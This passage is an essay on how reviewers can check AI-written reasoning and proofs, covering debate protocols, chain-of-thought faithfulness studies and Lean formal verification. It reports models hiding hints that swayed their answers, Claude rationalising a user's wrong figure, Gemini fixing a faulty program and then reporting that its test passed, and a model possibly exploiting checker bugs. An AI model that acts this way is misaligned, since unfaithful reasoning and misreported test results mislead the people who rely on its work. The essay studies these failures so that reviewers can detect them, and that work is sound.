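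Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove the restriction to averages for the same class of problems. In their example, a claim is true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it, and one model asserts that two-thirds do. If there is no such majority, the model must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it said supported the claim. An opponent who picks one of those at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error, and ten independent picks give at least a 94 per cent chance. If the model had asserted that 50 papers out of 99 supported the claim, the opponent would win by pointing out that a single error would overturn the majority. Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. But the debaters have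 to start from a complete list of papers, because the speed-limit problem would come back if the first model could choose which ones to list.

It is also unclear whether real models would learn to behave as the theory predicts. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a language model with about one billion parameters as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The models didn't become reliably truthful. Training led to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or to uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, but a model that small may have been too weak to play the game.

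Stability is a particularly bad fit for mathematics. The other seven towns might overturn the article on speed limits, but no omitted fact can overturn a valid proof. However, one false step can ruin a proof, while the article would survive an error about one of its five towns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters might have to prove mathematical claims in Lean and use estimates only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

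## Does it matter whether the written reasoning is how the model reached its answer?

Mathematicians often guess a theorem from examples and find the proof later. Readers don't value the proof less for that, because they want to know whether the theorem is true. Sometimes, though, a reader wants to know about the model itself, such as whether its next answer will be right or whether it just agrees with whoever is asking. She then needs to know whether the written reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

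In the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of studies of what happens inside language models, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced the internal activity that led to its answer, 95. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised table, in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. The closest such number to 92 is 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

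That derivation is correct, so a reader can rely on it for the sum of 36 and 59. She learns much less from it about how the model would handle longer sums. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a rough total and a last digit aren't enough to add 4,836 and 2,759. The answer is near 7,600 and ends in 5, which fits 7,595 but also 7,585 and 7,605. The model may have another method for such sums, but she couldn't learn that from its explanation.

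In another example, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4. The model worked backwards from this, dividing 4 by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its reasoning to arrive at the new one. But when the problem involved the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it got the root right whatever the user suggested.

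A reader with a calculator would find that the cosine is about 0.755 and could reject the model's figure of 0.8 without knowing where it came from. But she would have to find out how the model got 0.8 to learn that it adjusts its working to suit the user. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes this as the difference between written reasoning that serves as computation and reasoning that rationalises an answer afterwards.

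### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing a model's internal activity takes a lot of work, so researchers more often test faithfulness using only the model's outputs. In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left the hint out also tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it.

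Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, but the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of cases, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the tests, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. Judging the responses in Young's test by a second method raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent. None of these percentages should therefore be treated as a fixed property of a model.

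Another of Young's results is probably more worrying for reviewers, who, like most readers, see only the finished text. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' written reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, but the gap appeared in all 12 models.

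*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a professor's remark prompts a student to reconsider option A, and she notices a fact she had missed. That fact is her real reason for choosing A, even if she never mentions the professor. This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a false account. But Young always hinted at a wrong answer, so any reasons the models found for switching were bad. Someone deciding whether to trust the model would want to know how easily a hint can lead it to bad reasons.

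### Steps that help without making sense

Written steps can improve a model's answers even when they are unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm explored it, and a correct path. For some models, they shuffled the records so that each maze appeared with the record for a different maze.

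Models trained on correct records solved 79.9 per cent of new mazes of the same type, while those trained on shuffled records solved 83.3 per cent. Models trained without records solved 10.0 per cent. The researchers also trained models on cave-like mazes and tested them on another type with open chambers and loops. In that test, models trained on correct records solved 62.1 per cent of the mazes, and those trained on shuffled records solved 95.4 per cent.

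Even models that had learned from correct records sometimes wrote an invalid search and then gave a correct path. Further training that rewarded only correct paths made invalid searches slightly rarer in the model trained on the first type of maze, but much more common in the one trained on cave-like mazes. That model's accuracy on cave-like mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

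Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that calling such text "thinking" is dangerous because it encourages people to believe the text shows how the model works. The maze results partly support this, since they show that steps can be useful without meaning what they appear to mean. But these models wrote irrelevant searches because the researchers had trained them to. A large model that learned from human writing may well use its words in something closer to their ordinary sense.

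Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared the reasoning that helps models most with the reasoning people find easiest to follow. They trained four models to answer questions about short passages, using four kinds of reasoning:

- DeepSeek-R1's own working
- summaries of that working
- explanations that another model wrote afterwards
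- correct steps that a simple algorithm produced by picking out the relevant facts

Training on R1's working gave the best results for three of the four models, while the algorithm's steps generally helped the models least. But when the researchers asked 100 people to rate the reasoning, with 25 people seeing each kind, the algorithm's steps scored 4.84 out of 5 for how easy each step was to follow, and R1's working scored 3.46.

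The raters also gave the algorithm's steps 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, although no model had written those steps. A clear explanation can evidently make people feel they understand a model even if it doesn't describe what the model did. The study measured how useful the reasoning was for training other models, so it doesn't show how much R1 relied on its own written reasoning.

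### When a model needs the steps

There is a good general argument that a language model sometimes needs its written steps to reach an answer. A model performs a fixed number of calculations in sequence for each word or piece of a word. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) explains that writing out steps removes this limit, because the model can use what it has already written as input for the next calculation. If a problem needs a longer sequence of calculations than the model can do in one go, the model has to use the text it writes for part of the calculation.

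METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested what this means for readers in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). CoT stands for "chain of thought", a common name for a model's written reasoning. The researchers chose mathematics problems that a model had got wrong ten times out of ten, and added a clue to the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, as Anthropic's hints had, but others took some working out. One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of mock Latin. The line has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056.

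METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that were too complex for the model to use without written steps. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing the main steps of working out the clue nor mentioning that it was using one. This standard is more lenient than Anthropic's. The models often didn't say they had used a clue, even a complex one, but their working showed it. Another model that read the working without seeing the clue detected 99.3 per cent of the cases where the solver had used one, and correctly identified 96.2 per cent of the genuine solutions.

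The researchers had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, which may have made the models more open about using them. METR also accepts that necessary steps may not be intelligible. The maze models are an example, since they did much better with written steps that made no sense for the maze they were given. But METR found that the steps were readable in the three large models it tested, which is better evidence about such models than the maze results are.

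Experiments also suggest that models rely on their steps more when problems are hard. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by a small Google model, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases in school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on harder reasoning problems. The kind of alteration mattered much less than the difficulty. When the researchers changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, 64.5 per cent of the answers were wrong.

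*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers trained a separate program to predict each model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared how early it could do this with how early another model could predict the answer from the text. On general knowledge questions, the program could predict the answer long before the other model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two predictions improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. The average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on general knowledge. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap only fell from 0.435 on general knowledge to 0.227 on the science questions, so some of its written reasoning on hard questions may still have played no part in reaching the answer.

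Newer models can also write steps they don't need. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. For most of the general-purpose models, the answer depended on the missing sentence less than 18 per cent of the time. But the tasks were school mathematics and judging whether text was positive or negative, which such models hardly need to reason about. A model can also fill in a missing sentence from the rest, so the reasoning as a whole may have mattered more than these results suggest.

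Even when some steps matter, it is hard to tell which ones by reading. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, repeatedly restarted small models from different points in their reasoning to see how each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that it might have put point A in the wrong place. The second remark uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent, while the first changed nothing, although the two look equally important. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline, but missed much of what the restarts showed. Du and colleagues didn't test human readers.

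### A theorem, a recommendation and a deployed system

A mathematician who wants to know whether a single theorem is true can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. She might still want to know how, perhaps to use the same method elsewhere.

A recommendation that someone will act on once is harder to check, because true reasons can support a bad choice if the writer left out the reasons against it. Suppose a charity asks a model which of two buildings to rent and mentions that the director likes the first. The model recommends the first and gives five good, true reasons. The charity needs to know whether the director's preference determined this recommendation, but not whether the model is reliable in general. To find out, it could ask again without mentioning the director, or say that the director prefers the second building. If the recommendation changes, the five reasons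 probably didn't produce it, and someone should make the case for the other building before the charity signs a lease.

How the model reaches its answers matters most when a system will handle many cases that nobody reviews. People already rely on written reasoning to learn this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did.

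Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which of 20,000 patients a year should see a specialist first. A doctor reads its explanations for 50 patients and finds the reasoning sound and every decision right. If the explanations played no part in the decisions, she has learned only that the model got those 50 cases right. A model that gets 5.8 per cent of cases wrong would still get 50 in a row right about one time in 20, and it would misjudge about 1,160 patients a year.

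The real rate could be worse if later patients differ from the first 50. For example, the model may have relied on which clinic referred each patient, and the sickest patients in the sample may all have come from the same clinic. Its explanations could cite the right symptoms every time, and it would still fail when a different clinic referred someone seriously ill. The doctor could test for this by changing only the clinic's name and checking whether the decision changes.

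In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do when the input changes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a line of code that multiplies a random fraction below 1 by 10, rounds down and adds 2. The result can be any whole number from 2 to 11, but the model usually put the top of the range at 9. The code called the 10 "max" and the 2 "min", which suggests a range that ends near 10. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake fell from 26 of 30 answers to one.

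An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2, which is very little for a system that will make thousands of decisions. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three tools for reading a model's internal activity would help another model predict the effect of such changes. None of them led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, so for now the doctor would do better to change the clinic's name and run the case again.

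## What can a reviewer do when careful reading is not enough?

A reviewer who has only a finished text can't change the prompt and run the model again, but she can check the text in several ways that make a bad step harder to miss. The quickest takes a few minutes with a pencil, and the most thorough has a computer check every line.

### A tidy proof of a false theorem

The short, invented proof below has a mistake in its most routine line. The supposed theorem is that if *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers and *a*² divides *b*³, then *a* divides *b*.

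1. Take any prime *p*. Let *p*ʳ be the highest power of *p* that divides *a*, and *p*ˢ the highest power that divides *b*.
2. The highest power of *p* that divides *a*² is then *p*²ʳ, and the highest that divides *b*³ is *p*³ˢ.
3. Since *a*² divides *b*³, 2*r* ≤ 3*s*.
4. Halving gives *r* ≤ 3*s*/2 and, since *r* and *s* are whole numbers, *r* ≤ *s*.
5. This holds for every prime, so *a* divides *b*.

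A mathematician who skims this proof will probably look at lines 1 and 5, where it splits the problem into primes and puts it back together. Both lines are correct. She may also remember that the same argument works if *a*² divides *b*², or if *a*³ divides *b*². The error is in line 4, which looks like routine simplification. If *s* is 2, *r* can be 3. Taking *p* = 2 then gives *a* = 8 and *b* = 4, so *a*² and *b*³ are both 64. Therefore *a*² divides *b*³, but *a* does not divide *b*.

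### Checks that need only a pencil

Before reading a proof, a reviewer can write down what it is supposed to prove and what each term means, taking the definitions from a textbook rather than the text under review. This takes minutes and would have exposed the answer in First Proof's June round that relied on an invented definition, as well as others that proved an easier theorem than the problem asked for. It wouldn't help with the five-line proof, which has a clear claim and no unusual terms.

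She can also cover the next line and work out for herself what should follow. At line 4 she would halve both sides and get *r* ≤ 3*s*/2. She would then uncover the line and see that it claims *r* ≤ *s*, which is more than she could derive. This is much slower than reading, and it works badly for steps she couldn't have found herself, which are often the ones that matter most.

Experiments give some support to making readers do part of the work. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) reports three experiments in which students were given a booklet that taught them to explain the logical links in a proof to themselves as they read. These students understood proofs better or engaged with them more closely, and in a real course the benefit lasted beyond the first test. But the experiments didn't test whether students caught more errors. *To Trust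 or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes a study of 199 people who made decisions with an AI's advice. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw it with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so reviewers may not keep up such habits unless an editor insists.

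A reviewer can test the claim itself by trying small and extreme cases. In the example, the theorem holds for *b* = 1, 2 and 3 but fails for *b* = 4. It also holds for 6, 10 and 15, because it is true whenever *b* has no repeated prime factor. About 61 per cent of whole numbers are like this, so a reviewer who tried three at random would miss the mistake about 22 per cent of the time. It is better to choose awkward values on purpose, such as zero, one and powers of a single prime.

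The method also works on prose. If an argument for cutting a speed limit from 30 to 20 would equally support cutting it to 5, the writer has probably left out a premise about the drawbacks of slower traffic.

### Looking things up and starting again

To check a citation, a reviewer has to open the source, find the theorem and check that its conditions hold where the proof uses it. This is well worth doing for machine-written proofs, given how many bad citations the June referees found. At ten minutes each, 30 references would take five hours, which is at least half the time mathematicians say they spend refereeing an average paper. If she can't check them all, she should start with the references that replace a step of the argument. She will still miss a mistake in the cited theorem itself.

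Sometimes the best check is to put the text aside and write the argument again. *Even more on AI and math* is a computer scientist's account of doing this. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell had used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to solve a problem the writer had first posed in 2015. The proof was more than seven pages long, and the writer struggled to see the idea behind it or keep all its notation in his head, even though the problem was in his own field. He and O'Donnell had the AI look for faults and try many examples, but it found nothing wrong. Still dissatisfied, he proved a slightly stronger version of the theorem himself in two pages.

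The reviewer could now be sure the theorem was true, but he still only suspected that the seven-page proof was correct. Few reviewers could have confirmed the theorem this way. He thought he could do it only because he had spent so much time on related results earlier, and it helped that the AI had told him what the answer was.

Rewriting takes less effort for ordinary prose. An editor asked Claude to revise a paper's abstract and thought the result looked good, but wrote a new one from scratch anyway. While writing it, the editor noticed that Claude had included things the abstract didn't need and had emphasised some that weren't very important.

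### Asking for the other side

Rewriting an argument won't reveal facts that the writer left out, such as what happened in the seven towns missing from the article on speed limits. Unless the argument is a deductive proof, a reviewer should ask the author what the strongest evidence against the conclusion is and how they looked for it.

It also helps a reviewer to ask herself whether she would have judged the same evidence in the same way if it had supported the other side. In *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), people with strong views on capital punishment read studies about whether it deters murder. They tended to find fault with the studies they disagreed with. Telling them to be fair made little difference, but the bias largely disappeared when they had to ask themselves this question.

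Language models can search for contrary evidence quickly, but a model asked to find flaws in an argument will usually report some whether or not they are real. The reviewer can save time by asking for objections that she can check, such as a counterexample or a particular set of data. In one case in 2026, an AI system proved that a step in a model-written document was wrong, and a mathematician who had read the document confirmed that he had missed the mistake.

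### A second reader

A second reader can help a lot if she misses different flaws from the first. The referee described earlier passes 95 per cent of sound arguments and 20 per cent of flawed ones, so if half of a source's arguments are sound, one that she passes is 83 per cent likely to be sound. If a second reader is just as good and makes mistakes independently of the first, an argument that both pass is 96 per cent likely to be sound. But if the second reader misses 70 per cent of the flaws that the first missed, the figure is only 87 per cent.

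Two copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, even if their comments look different. The computer scientist and O'Donnell each asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to criticise the two-page proof. One copy's review was full of compliments, while the other's had few and included requests for more precision, but both copies ended up accepting the proof. An editor would probably gain more by using another company's model as the second reader, hiding the first reader's verdict from it, and giving each reader a different job, such as opening the references or trying to construct counterexamples.

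A model can at least read texts that no person has time to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted. Within hours of the posting, readers using AI models reported problems in the proof.

To find out how far to trust such a reader, a reviewer can plant mistakes in a correct proof and count how many it finds, much as the *BMJ* did with its human reviewers. Ten mistakes are too few to show much, because a reader that misses a quarter of mistakes on average would still have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all ten. Planted mistakes may also be easier to find than the ones a language model makes.

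### Letting a computer check the steps

A formal proof goes further than any of these methods because a computer checks every inference. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean. A fairly small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules of logic. Lean would reject line 4 of the five-line proof, however routine it looks, because 2*r* ≤ 3*s* doesn't imply *r* ≤ *s*.

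Formalising a proof used to take a huge amount of work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work to formalise. In 2026 Anthropic's system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that Taylor thinks any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify her own results. In July one mathematician who was sent a 12-page AI-written argument refused to read it and asked for a Lean version instead. Four hours later, the sender reported that another model had formalised all of it.

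In a November 2025 discussion in the Lean community's chat archive, *Discussion: AI-written mathematical proofs*, the mathematicians Emily Riehl and Terence Tao supported formalising only a paper's most delicate or intricate parts. Formalising a paper was still much harder then. Their approach is a sensible way to save work if errors are mostly in the hard steps, but a reviewer who applied it to the five-line proof might well leave out line 4. If a model wrote the proof, the reviewer should be more willing to formalise the dull parts too.

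### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what the author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean is to use its "natural numbers", which include zero. The resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

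That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in a working system. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. Suppose a model fails to prove the false theorem about *a*² and *b*³, then adds the condition that *b* has no repeated prime factor. The theorem is now true, so Lean will accept the proof. A reader who checks only that Lean accepted it could wrongly conclude that the original theorem holds, which would mean that 8 divides 4.

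In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, Dougherty and von Hippel (2026) describe several ways that formal checks of software can succeed without establishing what the reviewer needs to know. Someone might prove that a translation of a program from Python into Lean preserves its meaning, but only by assuming that the program eventually stops. That proof is useless if the worry was that the program might run forever. A model may also replace the problem with a simpler one. When Dougherty and von Hippel gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test, Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it had passed.

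Their other examples concern what a proof assumes. A proof can use the axiom of choice to show that something exists without giving a way to compute it, which doesn't help someone who wanted an algorithm. A proof about a nuclear reactor's controller may also depend on a description of how the temperature behaves, and the computer can't confirm that the description fits the reactor. Similarly, it can't confirm that a description of the drug trial's 400 patients is accurate.

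A published paper can also come with a formal proof of something less than its main result. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 results, and Buzzard found that in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper presented a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who had first written down the paper's claim would notice the difference by comparing it with the theorem in the code.

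For some theorems, even reading the statement takes a lot of work. One project needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups uses about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, which an AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

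That evidence doesn't rule out every bad definition. Suppose the formal theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a bad definition leaves one off the list, the theorem is false and the proof should fail. But if a bad definition adds something that doesn't belong, the theorem can still be true, and the proof may succeed without exposing the mistake.

One reader of Dougherty and von Hippel's essay guards against errors by writing the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. Any mistakes in them should then be ordinary slips, not changes that happen to make the theorems easier for a model to prove. A reviewer could do the same before opening the code. She would still need to know the subject well enough to write the right statement, so formal proof makes the reader's first and easiest check more important.

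### Can the checker itself be wrong?

A Lean project can compile without errors even if its main theorem hasn't been proved. This can happen when the file with the theorem isn't part of what the computer compiles, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells people to check that it is. They also need to confirm that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, because otherwise an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom.

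A proof that almost passes Lean's checks is not necessarily close to correct. Dougherty and von Hippel describe a computer scientist who thought he had solved a major problem because Lean found only a few remaining errors in his proof. Programmers can often fix the last errors by changing what the program does, but the theorem in a proof has to stay the same, and the last error may remain because the theorem is false.

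The kernel can also have bugs. In August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on faults in it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding such faults, and that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is partly circular. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. Con-leche's developers therefore wrote another version, con-ron, in a different programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to occur.

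This is the principle of the second reader again, and it works better here because people can inspect how the programs differ. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who led the work on con-leche, considers it only a theoretical danger so far that a model would secretly exploit a kernel bug. He had not seen an AI agent attempt it without being asked.

### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Mathlib, which more than 700 people have helped write, has about 2.5 million lines. The day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

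Their certification answers the four questions that Buzzard, nine days earlier, had recommended asking about such proofs. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several independent kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted the proof. To rule out the possibility that the code proved a different theorem, someone wrote a separate file that stated the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

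The fourth question, whether the statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, was unusually easy to answer. The hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points on one particular line. Mathlib already contained a formal version that experts had checked. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described this formalization before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

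Rubinstein ran his own checks on the University of Waterloo's computers (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that its theorem statements were identical to the originals, and six kernels accepted the new version.

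At ten seconds a line, the first version would take about 47,000 hours to read and the second 211 hours. The difference is partly due to how Alpöge wrote the first one. He initially said there was no paper because it would have been more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted that this length was a joke and that he had made the proof long on purpose. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and he expected most of it to prove unnecessary.

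Nobody has yet reproduced the reasoning in the ordinary way. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems, but as of 22 November it deduced the hypothesis from 13 other claims that it didn't fully prove. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Even so, the evidence for the theorem is much better than a referee's approval of an ordinary paper. That evidence also doesn't depend on Claude's record, because the kernels would have applied the same rules to a proof from a much less reliable source.

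### Two hundred characters

Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he also found with Claude, is at the other extreme. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

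In July 2026 Alpöge posted a map that takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and gives three others:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

If *x* and *y* are 0 and *z* is −1/4, the results are −1/4, 0 and 0. The results are the same if *x* = 1, *y* = −3/2 and *z* = 13/2. In that case, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, so the first result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Because two different inputs give the same output, the map has no inverse.

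The reader also has to confirm that the determinant is always −2. This takes longer by hand, but a standard algebra program can do it almost immediately. She doesn't need to trust Alpöge or Claude, or know how they found the map. The counterexample is 216 characters long, according to a news report that Human Progress reposted. Other people also verified it formally within a day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes one of these verifications, which used a different system called Isabelle.

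Yet a reader can check every line of this calculation and still not know why it works. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that the determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, and all of them vanish. A general map of this kind has only 120 adjustable coefficients in each of its three formulas, so finding one that makes every term vanish looks like a miracle. He therefore wrote an explanation that derives the example from geometry with as few miracles as possible. Reproducing the calculation shows a reader that the conjecture is false, but she needs an explanation like Tao's to see where the example came from or how to look for another.

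### Is a certificate enough?

Tao thinks a proof should give its readers more than a correct theorem. In the 2025 discussion, he argued that when people look for a proof, they try different strategies, compare earlier work and learn from failed attempts. Some of what they learn shapes how they write, including the order in which they introduce ideas. A machine's proof can pass every test and still lack this "penumbra of additional insight and understanding". In a 2026 lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao called for less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof to replace the first one.

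The mathematician Henry Cohn makes a practical case for the same view in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026). He argues that people who don't understand a subject often ask the wrong questions about it, so a machine that only supplies answers won't give them what they need. He thinks deep understanding comes only from reconstructing ideas for oneself, and that AI proofs often make that work miserable because they are full of complicated calculations whose purpose isn't explained. But he accepts that such proofs may be correct and contain important new ideas.

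Other people care more about whether a result is reliable. Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". In the 2025 discussion, Timothy Chow asked why the origin of an argument should matter once someone has properly vetted it, although he agreed with Tao that insight is valuable too. Neither claims that understanding is unimportant, but their remarks suggest that someone who only wants to use a theorem can reasonably settle for a good certificate.

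The Miller–Rabin test shows how this could work. Alpöge's proof also covers a more general hypothesis about functions related to zeta. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that, if this hypothesis is true, every odd composite number *n* fails the test for some base no larger than 2(ln *n*)². For a 300-digit number, that is about 954,000. If the number passes for every base up to this limit, a reader now has a proof that it is prime, and it no longer matters how anyone chose the bases. Other methods could already prove that such numbers are prime, so this changes little in practice. Still, she can rely on Bach's result without understanding Alpöge's proof.

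The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede would not call the 17 million lines a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand. This is a good description of what mathematicians have usually wanted from proofs, but it is no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. A reader who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true can accept the certificate, whether or not she calls it a proof.

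A reviewer may also be able to recover some of the understanding later. François Charton of Axiom told Physics World, in *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), that software could translate Lean proofs back into sketches and lemmas that mathematicians can work with. The mathematician David Bessis is more pessimistic, because people can't always follow proofs that a computer can verify. The reviewer would also need to check the translation, since a model could write a clear explanation that doesn't match the formal proof.

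A referee can therefore accept that a certified theorem is true and still send the paper back because nobody can learn anything from it. However, someone still has to understand the definitions to know that the certificate is for the right theorem. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions take up 5,600 lines.
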